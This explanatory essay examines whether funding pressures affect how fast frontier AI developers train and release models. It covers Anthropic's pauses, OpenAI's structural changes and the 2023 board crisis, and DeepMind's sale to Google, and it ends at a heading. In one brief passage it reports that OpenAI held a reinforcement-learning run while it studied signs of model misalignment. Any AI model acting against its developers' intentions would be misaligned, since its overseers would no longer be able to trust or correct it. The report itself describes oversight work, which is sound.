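# Does access to capital constrain how fast frontier AI developers move?

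## How frontier AI developers are funded and how money could affect their pace

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Training such a model requires large numbers of specialised chips for months, and running it for customers (inference) requires additional chips. The independent companies in this group have mostly spent more than their customers paid them, so they depend on investors, lenders and suppliers to cover the difference.

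Several of these companies also say that AI may be advancing too fast for safety work to keep up. Pace here means how quickly a developer trains, internally uses and releases more capable models. A developer that wanted to slow down would need its funders to accept that decision. Funders with enough influence to prevent a slowdown might also be able to demand one.

### Where the money comes from

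Customers pay developers through subscriptions or fees for each use of a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, that his company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. A company growing this fast can still lose money, as Amodei showed with hypothetical figures. In his example, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. The company also spends $10 billion this year training the next model, so it loses $7 billion for the year even though each model is profitable.

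Equity covers most of these gaps. Investors buy new shares and the company never has to repay them, but existing owners then hold a smaller share of the company. Anthropic's first funding round, in May 2021, raised $124 million, according to Philipp Dubach's *Two Anthropics*. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the company had raised $65 billion in one round at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which is the price of the whole company including the new money. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, described a "really big upfront cost" both for training models and for serving them.

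Unlike shareholders, lenders receive interest and repayment but no share in any later success, so they care mainly about the chance of default. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are promises that let the lender demand repayment or renegotiate if the borrower breaks them. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories can also draw on profits from their parent companies' advertising and other businesses, and no outside investor has to approve their next training run.

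The last source of funding is suppliers. Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. In a typical arrangement, a cloud or chip company buys shares in the developer, and the developer signs a contract to rent computing or buy chips. Much of the investment then returns to the supplier as sales. The developer gains computing it could not otherwise afford, but it cannot freely spend that money on salaries or use it to cover its expenses while it waits. If the developer grows quickly, the supplier profits from both its shares and its sales of computing or chips.

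### What a developer can slow down

News reports tend to conflate different kinds of slowdown. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay to its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a paused release in its headline and noted that the company's shares had risen on the news. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining until at least January. Pretraining is the first and usually most compute-intensive stage of training a large model, and the developer can delay it while still selling its current models. Its loss comes months later, when the successor and its revenue arrive late. Meanwhile the developer still pays rent on the chips reserved for the run, though it may be able to use them for customers or other research. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*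 (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during the delay and would make up part of the lost time.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A company that pauses at this stage has already paid for pretraining, so its money is tied up in an unfinished product. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold while it studied signs of misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intended. *Will Anthropic slow down?* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it monitored. At that rate, a company that monitored half of its internal inference would raise its total internal inference bill by about 10% for as long as the monitoring lasted.

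A developer that withholds a finished model has already paid for all of its training but doesn't sell it. This probably loses more revenue per month than any other kind of slowdown. It may also slow research the least, because staff can keep using the model inside the company. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was still unreleased in April 2026 when the company disclosed that the model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Two months later, Anthropic said Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code.

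A full stop ends training, new releases and the internal use of models to build better ones. Existing products would still earn money for a while. In conversation with Amodei, Patel suggested that a laboratory that stopped training would have about two months of profit before better models elsewhere took away its margins, though he did not base this on data. Amodei made the same point without a number, saying that a company that only serves its current models falls behind and loses its demand. Amodei (2026) has since rejected stopping on other grounds too, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

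### When capital counts as a constraint

Every company has a budget, so it is not enough to observe that developers need money. A stricter definition compares the pace a developer chooses with the pace it would choose if money were no object. Write *p*(*m*, *r*) for the pace it chooses, where *m* is the money it can get together with the terms on that money, and *r* is what its rivals do. Let *m\** be unlimited money without conditions. Capital constrains the developer if

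*p*(*m*, *r*) ≠ *p*(*m\**, *r*).

Under this definition, money could affect a developer's pace in either direction. Scarcity is slowing the developer down if it would go faster with unlimited money, while dependence on investors is speeding it up if it would go slower, for instance because it releases models early to have good figures for the next funding round. Both effects can occur in the same company at the same time, since it may lack the cash for a larger training run and therefore rush to release the model it already has.

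The comparison holds rivals' behaviour fixed so that it does not count effects of competition as effects of money. But rivals also depend on investors, and if every developer became financially independent at once, the whole industry might change pace even though no single company would have done so alone. Finding that access to capital does not constrain one developer therefore does not rule out a constraint on the industry as a whole.

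Nobody can run an experiment that varies a frontier developer's access to capital, so the available evidence is indirect. It consists of what contracts require, how share prices and funding terms respond to a slowdown, and whether a developer behaves differently once it has more cash.

### Four channels from money to pace

The most familiar way money affects a developer's pace is through its availability and price. Data centres take a year or two to build, so a developer has to reserve computing long before it knows what it will earn, and a supplier will want to know that the customer can pay. Amodei told Patel that a company with no revenue could not raise money, make compute deals or buy more compute for the following year. Price matters even when money is available. The $65 billion that Anthropic raised bought investors about 7% of the company, which was valued at $965 billion after the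 round. If investors had valued it at $450 billion before the round instead of $900 billion, the owners would have given up about 13% for the same sum. A developer facing the worse price may raise less, buy less computing and train a smaller model. It may also avoid announcing a slowdown just before a funding round, in which case the need for money favours speed.

Investors can also attach conditions. They may pay in tranches, with later ones due only if the company reaches a target, or they may ask for board seats and voting rights. If a tranche depended on revenue or a launch date, delay would directly cost the company money. Informal expectations are harder to trace, and they do not all favour speed. Fortune (2026) quotes an investor who had dinner with Dario Amodei during a $750 million fundraising in 2023 and noticed how frightened he was of AI's risks. The investor did not count this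 against him, and believed that language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026 tested how far its investors would support its safety position.

Compute commitments could also affect a developer's pace. These are contracts to pay for computing capacity over several years, often whether or not the company uses it. Amodei gave Patel the extreme case of a company that expects $1 trillion of annual revenue and orders computing to match. If revenue came to $800 billion, he said, no hedge could save the company from bankruptcy. Growth arriving a year later than forecast would be enough to bankrupt it. He said Anthropic therefore bought less computing than its most optimistic forecast would justify, and counted on its profit margins as a buffer between ordering too much and too little.

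Such computing commitments can speed up research when sales are weak. In Amodei's simplified model, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing and plans to use half for customers and half for research. If customers want less than expected, the company loses money but uses the spare capacity for research and trains stronger models. If customers want more, it earns more but has less capacity for research. The extra research can continue only while the company has cash, and its bills put it under pressure to turn that research into something it can sell.

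The fourth channel is the growth that a valuation assumes, which can affect even a company with plenty of cash. Dubach puts Anthropic's valuation at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026, with revenue of roughly $10 billion a year. The later valuation was 38 times revenue, so investors were paying mainly for future sales. If a slowdown lowers expected sales, the valuation can fall long before the company has trouble paying its bills. A lower valuation reduces the value of employees' shares and makes the next funding round more expensive. It may also affect the wider market, since companies whose share prices depend on expectations about AI make up roughly 40% of the US stock market, according to Axios. Heath thought in August 2026 that OpenAI's pause would have caused a strong reaction if its shares had been public. The rise in Anthropic's shares three months later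 shows that the reaction is not always a fall.

Keeping staff content during a pause also takes money. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an older forum post, points out that researchers who want to build more capable systems may quietly carry on during a pause, or leave and speed up a competitor. It suggests that companies plan in advance how to keep these employees content. Falling share values would make that harder, and some researchers would leave a paused laboratory however well it paid them, because they want to do the work.

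### Fear of rivals and shortage of chips

Two other explanations could produce the same behaviour without any help from investors.

People inside the laboratories most readily give competition as their reason for not slowing down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 calling for international means of slowing development, and signatories said that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back.

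Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks this comparison may make the problem look harder than it is. In an essay on restraining AI capabilities, he imagines two countries, one of them yours. The chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country is rushing, you have a reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so you may well prefer to hold back as well. Either outcome can therefore be stable, and much depends on what each side expects the other to do. Carlsmith also allows for a player who does not believe in the danger and rushes regardless.

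A developer with unlimited funds would still face the choice in Carlsmith's example. In practice, the fear of falling behind a rival gets mixed up with the need for money, since losing ground to a rival also means losing customers. The definition above helps to separate them. If a developer fears losing customers because it needs their payments to survive, unlimited money would remove the fear, and capital is the constraint. If it fears that a less careful company will build a dangerous system first, unlimited money would not remove the fear. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) describes a mixture of the two, warning that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks more acute.

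A physical shortage is easier to distinguish from a shortage of capital. When Patel asked why Anthropic had not ordered $10 trillion worth of computing for 2027, Amodei's first answer was that nobody could produce that much. He estimated that the industry was building about 10–15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, and that this was growing threefold a year. If the chips or electricity do not exist, more money cannot speed up the industry as a whole. The distinction is less clear for a single developer, because it may be able to outbid others for the limited supply.

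### How long the money lasts

A company's runway is how long it can pay its bills from the money it holds if it raises no more. The calculation starts with cash in hand, adds each month's revenue, and subtracts that month's running costs and committed payments:

*C*ₜ = *C*₀ + Σ (*R*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ − *K*ᵢ), summed over months *i* = 1 to *t*.

*C*₀ is starting cash, *R* revenue, *O* running costs such as salaries, and *K* payments the company has already promised, mostly for computing. The runway ends in the first month when *C*ₜ reaches zero.

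A hypothetical developer has $24 billion in cash. It earns $2 billion in the first month, and its revenue rises by $0.1 billion every month after that. Each month it spends $1 billion on running costs and $3 billion on committed payments. Its deficit is $2 billion in the first month and shrinks by $0.1 billion a month until revenue covers all its spending in month 21. By then the company has used $21 billion and has $3 billion left, so it never needs another investor.

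Now suppose the developer pauses all training for the first six months. During the pause, revenue stays at $2 billion a month, running costs fall by $0.2 billion, and the committed payments continue in full. Growth then resumes at the old rate.

| End of month | Cash without a pause ($ billion) | Cash with a six-month pause ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |
| 6 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| 12 | 6.6 | 2.7 |
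| 14 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | −5.7 |
| 26 | above 3.0 and rising | −7.8 |

When the pause ends, the two companies' balances differ by only $0.3 billion. The gap widens afterwards because the paused company is six months behind on growth but has the same computing costs. It runs out of money in month 14 and would need $7.8 billion in outside funding to last until revenue covers its costs.

Each month of pause adds $1.8 billion to the funding this company needs. It has $3 billion to spare, so it could pause for only one month on its own money. How long it could pause depends mostly on its committed payments. If it could cancel or resell half its computing during the pause, each month would cost only $0.3 billion, and it could pause for all six months and still have $1.2 billion at the lowest point.

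The assumptions are too generous if customers leave during a pause, and too harsh if the company uses idle training chips to serve more customers. Real cases will differ mainly in these two things and in the size of the commitments. For Anthropic, only its stock market filing made those commitments public in detail.

### Whether a laboratory can afford to stop

Contributors to online forums on AI safety have argued at length over whether investors would let a laboratory pause development. Those who think investors would not allow it argue that a company that announces a halt is telling its funders that the next model will be late or may never come. Its valuation falls and new money becomes expensive or disappears, while payments on its compute contracts still fall due. It then has to cut staff and computing, including the computing its safety researchers use, so the pause destroys the safety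 work it was meant to make time for.

A related argument reaches the opposite conclusion, that pressure from investors could slow developers down. If markets turned against AI, investors would want profits, and companies would move people from ambitious research to products that sell now. Frontier progress would then slow even though no one had chosen to be cautious. Both arguments assume that investors have strong influence over developers, but they differ over what investors want, which may depend on whether money is plentiful.

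Others think a leading laboratory has slack it chooses not to use. Its existing products bring in money, investors compete for its shares, and its lead gives it some months before a rival catches up. Carlsmith calls using that time for safety "burning a lead", and distinguishes it from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing down even if that means falling behind. People who see slack at Anthropic point to its quarrel with the Department of Defense, which they thought had improved its standing with customers. That dispute is a weak comparison for slowing down, because customers kept their product throughout, whereas a halt to model improvement would affect what they pay for. Sceptics add that a company can make the gesture only once, and that if nobody follows, it will have given away its lead for nothing.

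Anthropic's conduct partly supports each side. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it thought its models unsafe. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told Transformer in *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped such commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, and that neither had come. His explanation was about other companies and governments, and he did not mention investors. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, partly agrees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he writes that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, that it sometimes does not, and that it is still racing towards superintelligence. If he is right that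 Anthropic sometimes makes such sacrifices, lack of money cannot excuse every occasion on which it chose to keep going.

The two camps often have pauses of different lengths in mind. A leading developer with cash in hand can probably delay one pretraining run by some weeks, and the forum argument about collapse hardly applies to that case. It is less clear that a developer could sustain an open-ended halt, because nobody has measured how quickly existing models lose their appeal. Patel guesses two months, and a forum contributor guesses six to twelve. For a pause of intermediate length, the camps disagree about whether investors would refuse to lend or invest the $7.8 billion in the invented example, or the developer would never ask for it.

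## OpenAI from 2015 to 2025: changing its structure to raise money

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. At first it had no investors, sold nothing and relied on donations. By the end of 2025 it was a company worth around $500 billion, and the nonprofit owned about a quarter of it. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019 and again in 2025, and both times it said it could not otherwise raise enough money.

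Many documents from OpenAI's early years became public through a lawsuit by Musk, who left in 2018 and later founded the rival developer xAI. He accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose. Although each side published the emails and diary entries that helped its case, the founders wrote them years before the dispute reached court, and some give precise figures for what OpenAI thought it needed.

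### What donations could pay for

The OpenAI nonprofit received much less than the $1 billion endowment from wealthy backers that *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) described. In a post arguing for its second restructuring, OpenAI (2024) reported $137 million in cash donations, along with computing credits and discounts worth $1.8 million from Amazon and at least $50 million each from Microsoft and Google. The donors included the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose 2017 grant came with a board seat.

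In November 2017, Musk complained that he had supplied 70% of the cash and that people named on the website had given nothing, according to Brockman's notes, which OpenAI reproduced in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). Musk gave less than $45 million in total, and other donors eventually gave more than $90 million, according to OpenAI figures in Fortune (2024). If his 70% was right, the others had given at most $19 million by November 2017 and gave at least $70 million later. Donations were therefore still growing, but far too slowly for what the founders were planning.

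Their plans had changed because researchers had begun to use computing differently. In emails that OpenAI (2024) released during the lawsuit, Sutskever explained in June 2017 that a large cluster of chips had once only let a laboratory run many experiments at the same time. Researchers had since learned to use hundreds of graphics chips (GPUs) together in a single experiment. He thought 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger than before. A month later he asked for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000, which he expected to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year. Donors could cover that, but he also expected the hardware bill to grow exponentially every year, and thought that reaching AGI might take just under $10 billion in hardware.

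The billions were thus a forecast, and it is less clear that lack of money was slowing OpenAI at the time. In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his notes that OpenAI could need at most $150 million in 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. If both men were right, capital was hardly a constraint yet, but there are reasons for doubt. Brockman was drafting what to tell Musk, so his remark may have been partly a negotiating position. He also wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI was losing people almost entirely over pay, and Sutskever at the time considered the number of talented researchers its main bottleneck.

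### Money refused for the sake of control

The founders had already turned down money from Musk. In the summer of 2017 they agreed with him that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, then spent six weeks negotiating who would run it. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares, the chief executive post and initial control of the board. Brockman and Sutskever told him they feared he would end up with absolute control over AGI. He replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay. After the talks failed, he proposed moving OpenAI into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion and more to follow. OpenAI refused, saying its team did not want to work at Tesla.

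They also considered selling digital tokens to raise $10 billion, until Musk withdrew his support in January 2018, saying the sale would destroy OpenAI's credibility. Brockman then told him that possible backers had some appetite for donating but a "very large appetite for investments". Musk resigned in February, and in December he wrote that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately" and had no chance against Google without a dramatic change.

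Some of the founders also stood to become rich. Fortune (2026) quotes a line from Brockman's diary that Musk's side used against OpenAI: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever had admitted to Musk and Altman that the prospect of financial returns had influenced their decisions. A wish for shares could explain why they preferred a company to a charity, but it does not discredit the estimates of computing costs, which Sutskever had sent to Musk before the argument over ownership began.

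### The capped-profit company

In March 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a compromise between a charity and an ordinary company. Investors and employees could share in its profits, but only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit. The multiple was 100 for the first investors. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower, since later investors would take less risk.

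Suppose an investor puts in a sum *I* in return for a share *s* of the profits, with a cap of *k* times the investment. If the company pays out *D* in total over its life, the investor receives

payout = min(*sD*, *kI*).

Suppose an investor put $10 million into the first round for 1% of profits. The investor's return is capped at $1 billion, the figure TechCrunch calculated when OpenAI announced the plan. If OpenAI eventually pays out $20 billion, the investor receives $200 million and the cap has no effect. If it pays out $100 billion, the investor's share reaches the cap. If it pays out $500 billion, 1% would be $5 billion, but the investor keeps $1 billion and the other $4 billion goes to the nonprofit.

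With a cap of 10 times the investment instead of 100, the same investor's returns would stop at $100 million. A forum post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, collects what OpenAI and the press disclosed about the later caps. Altman said in 2021 that the caps were down to single digits. In 2023 journalists reported that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate a cap doubles in about four years, and an investor whose returns grew more slowly than 20% a year would never reach it.

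The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. Investors signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came before their returns, and only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The first round raised just over $100 million. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion for a minority stake with capped returns, and OpenAI kept the cap secret. Brockman told Kahn that Microsoft also had the right to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not used it. Microsoft's Azure became OpenAI's preferred cloud, so part of the investment was likely to return to Microsoft as payment for computing. Microsoft also became the preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, although Brockman said that OpenAI had no obligation to license anything.

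Microsoft invested more than seven times as much as OpenAI had ever received in cash donations, which is the clearest evidence from OpenAI's early history that capital changed its pace. When OpenAI announced the new company, it said it had decided to grow much faster than it had planned at its founding. Donations at their existing level could not have paid for that growth.

The need for money also led OpenAI to release a product earlier than it had intended. In March 2019 it said it would focus exclusively on new technology, and hoped to work out how to make a return only after it had created safe AGI. In 2024 it wrote that by 2020, to raise more capital, it had to show that it could earn revenue before AGI, and so it built its first product. When it wrote this, OpenAI was trying to justify another change of structure and had reason to stress how much it depended on investors, but it was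 still admitting that fundraising had changed its plans.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors made the decision: Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion by then, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within five days the board had agreed to let Altman return, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who kept his seat.

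On 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had helped dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, and Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly promised to match their pay.

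Microsoft also had influence over OpenAI's computing supply. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment, much of which was to come as cloud computing. Microsoft did not publicly threaten to withhold computing, and said it remained committed to the partnership.

The other investors had fewer options. Reuters reported that some were considering legal action against the board, but the investors had agreed in writing that the mission came first. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Employees hoping to sell therefore had a financial reason to want him back, since a job at Microsoft might replace their salaries but not necessarily the value of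 their shares.

Money and loyalty both gave employees a reason to sign, so it is hard to separate their effects. Nobody has published a breakdown of the signatures by shares held. But OpenAI had been hiring quickly, so its staff must have included many recent arrivals with little to sell. About nine in ten employees signed, so most of these newcomers probably did too. The share sale is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

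The board's conduct also weakened its position. It gave employees no specific example of what Altman had done, and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Toner later said that the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them if he found out. The secrecy left them without allies among the staff or at Microsoft. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and had not foreseen the upheaval.

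The board's silence helps explain why staff turned against it, but Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave credible. Without that offer, hundreds of researchers would have had to find or start another company with enough chips for their work, and the board could have waited to see how many left. In that sense, a funder's resources probably decided the outcome. The danger to OpenAI was that its researchers would continue their work elsewhere, not that it would soon run out of cash.

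The dispute does not seem to have been about pace. WilmerHale's review found that the dismissal arose from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about safety, the speed of development or OpenAI's finances. The review was not fully independent, because the new board had commissioned it, but Emmett Shear, the second interim chief executive, also said at the time that the directors had not acted over a specific disagreement about safety. The episode therefore shows capital affecting who controlled OpenAI. The episode could still influence pace later, since a board that wanted to stop a training run would know how easily the staff and their work could move to a large investor. Toner and McCauley went further in *The Economist* in 2024, writing that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives.

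### Funding that depended on a new structure

Within a year investors were asking for changes to OpenAI's structure. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, and SiliconANGLE's *Confirming reports, OpenAI details plans to turn into a for-profit company* (2024) cites reports that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not reorganise within two years. In December OpenAI wrote that investors required conventional equity to provide the amounts it now needed. It planned to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The new corporation would run and control the business, and the nonprofit would hire its own staff for charitable work in areas such as health and education.

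SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, made part of its investment in OpenAI depend on the change. SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out an investment of up to $40 billion, which valued the company at $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank planned to have other investors provide $10 billion of this. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025. The second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI had recapitalised its "economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion otherwise. Missing the deadline would therefore have cut the maximum investment from $40 billion to $20 billion.

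A waterfall sets the order in which a company pays out profits to its owners and any limits on what each can receive. SoftBank's condition was about profits. Its announcement set no target for revenue, model releases or training, and did not require the nonprofit to give up control. OpenAI had originally planned for the nonprofit to do so, but met resistance from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, who both supervise charities. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new corporation.

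In October, SoftBank's board still approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its own share, provided that OpenAI completed the restructuring, according to a report relayed in Free Malaysia Today's *SoftBank approves remaining US$22bil of OpenAI investment* (2025). SoftBank paid on 26 December, and its *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025) puts the resulting stake at about 11%. Other investors had added $11 billion, bringing the total to $41 billion. So SoftBank, at least, did not require OpenAI to remove the nonprofit from control in exchange for its investment.

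By then SoftBank's condition may also have put much less pressure on OpenAI. The recapitalisation implied that OpenAI was worth about $500 billion, but SoftBank was still buying at the $260 billion valuation agreed in March, so it had a strong reason to pay. If it had invested less, OpenAI might have sold the same shares to someone else for nearly twice as much, although another buyer would probably have wanted the profit caps removed too.

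### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation, a stake worth around $130 billion, KPBS (2025) reported. Microsoft received 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Employees and other investors held the rest. Taylor (2025), the board's chairman, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would receive more shares if OpenAI's valuation passed a certain milestone.

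Replacing capped claims on profits with ordinary shares changed how much the nonprofit could expect to receive in different scenarios. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at an average of 10 times their investment, and were paid first under the old structure. They could receive at most $100 billion, and the nonprofit would get everything after that. The table compares this hypothetical case with a simple 26% shareholding.

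| Total paid out over the company's life ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share under the caps ($ billion) | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the company ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 20.8 |
| 135 | 35 | 35.1 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 260 |

The nonprofit does better with shares if OpenAI is a moderate success, and much worse if OpenAI becomes as profitable as its founders thought AGI would make it. The real caps varied between investors and OpenAI never published them all, so nobody outside the company could calculate a fair exchange. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* reported before the deal that valuation experts could not say whether the nonprofit's claim was worth closer to $1 billion or $100 billion. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, inferred from a tax filing that the nonprofit was probably entitled to no more than half of future profits. The 26% stake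 the nonprofit received is about half that upper limit.

Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI changed at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, while OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until it was verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI could now buy computing from more suppliers, but its commitment to Azure would make any long delay more expensive.

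### Safety powers in the agreements with the attorneys general

The attorneys general obtained several protections before agreeing not to object. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the main ones, and the California Attorney General's (2025) memorandum with OpenAI gives more detail. Only the nonprofit can appoint the corporation's directors, and it can also remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

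The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to reduce risks, and can halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board but can attend all of its meetings. California must receive at least 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as giving up its sole right to appoint directors.

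On paper, these terms address the worry that a shortage of money would lead OpenAI to neglect caution. If the committee considered a model dangerous, the corporation's directors could not object that a delay would upset investors or put the next funding round at risk. But the committee's power depends on what counts as a safety issue and which activities it can stop. The agreements expressly mention halting releases, but not halting a training run or the internal use of a model. California's memorandum does give the committee an "effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security, including in model development, but OpenAI and the committee could disagree about whether that covers training.

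Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did use its strongest power when it dismissed Altman, which complicates his claim, but the result supports his doubts about how much that power is worth. The two boards began with the same members apart from Kolter, and OpenAI had a year to give the nonprofit a second director who did not sit on both. The campaign group Not For Private Gain pointed out that the nonprofit's right to remove directors is not exclusive, and argued that how OpenAI carried out the agreement might matter more than the legal terms.

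The demand for conventional equity changed who would receive OpenAI's profits, and for a few months OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control as well. The attorneys general prevented that, and OpenAI still received SoftBank's money. The money probably helped OpenAI move faster, although none of the published conditions required it to. Without the restructuring, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion, which would probably have meant less computing or a hurried search for other funds. Altman also said when SoftBank made its final payment that it would help OpenAI "move faster", though a chief executive would be expected to say that about a new shareholder.

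### The outcome of Musk's lawsuit

Musk's lawsuit could have upset these arrangements, because he claimed that OpenAI had no right to build a profit-making business out of a charity. A jury in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony. The jurors found that he had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury's role was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, accepted its finding (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*).

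The verdict left the 2025 structure in place and removed an obstacle to a stock market listing, which OpenAI later postponed. It did not establish that the need for capital justified moving away from a pure nonprofit, or that the founders had acted properly in doing so. Musk said he would take the case to a federal appeals court, according to The Free Press Journal. His chances may be slim, because Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding on the deadline, which Fortune (2026) noted was a question of fact.

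## Google DeepMind and Meta: AI development paid for from other profits

OpenAI changed its legal form twice to attract investors, whereas DeepMind sold itself in 2014 to Google, which already made large profits from advertising. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded the London laboratory in 2010. Google paid a reported £400 million for it, and Facebook (now Meta) had also tried to buy it. After the sale, DeepMind no longer had to look for investors, but a single owner decided its budget.

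### The safety conditions of DeepMind's sale

DeepMind's founders asked Google to set up an ethics board to oversee their technology. They also wanted that technology kept out of military and intelligence work, and Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed. In 2019 *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* reported that the contract behind the board, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, gave the board control of any AGI that DeepMind built.

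Neither condition held up well. For years Google would not say who sat on the board, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. From 2018, Google's AI principles ruled out work on weapons, but the company dropped that pledge in February 2025 and explained the change in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. In 2024, TIME reported that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts.

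Such promises are hard to enforce once the buyer owns the whole company. The founders could protest or resign, but as far as is publicly known, no outside body had the right to enforce the terms. OpenAI's later promises differed in this respect because it made them to two attorneys general.

### The failed bid for independence

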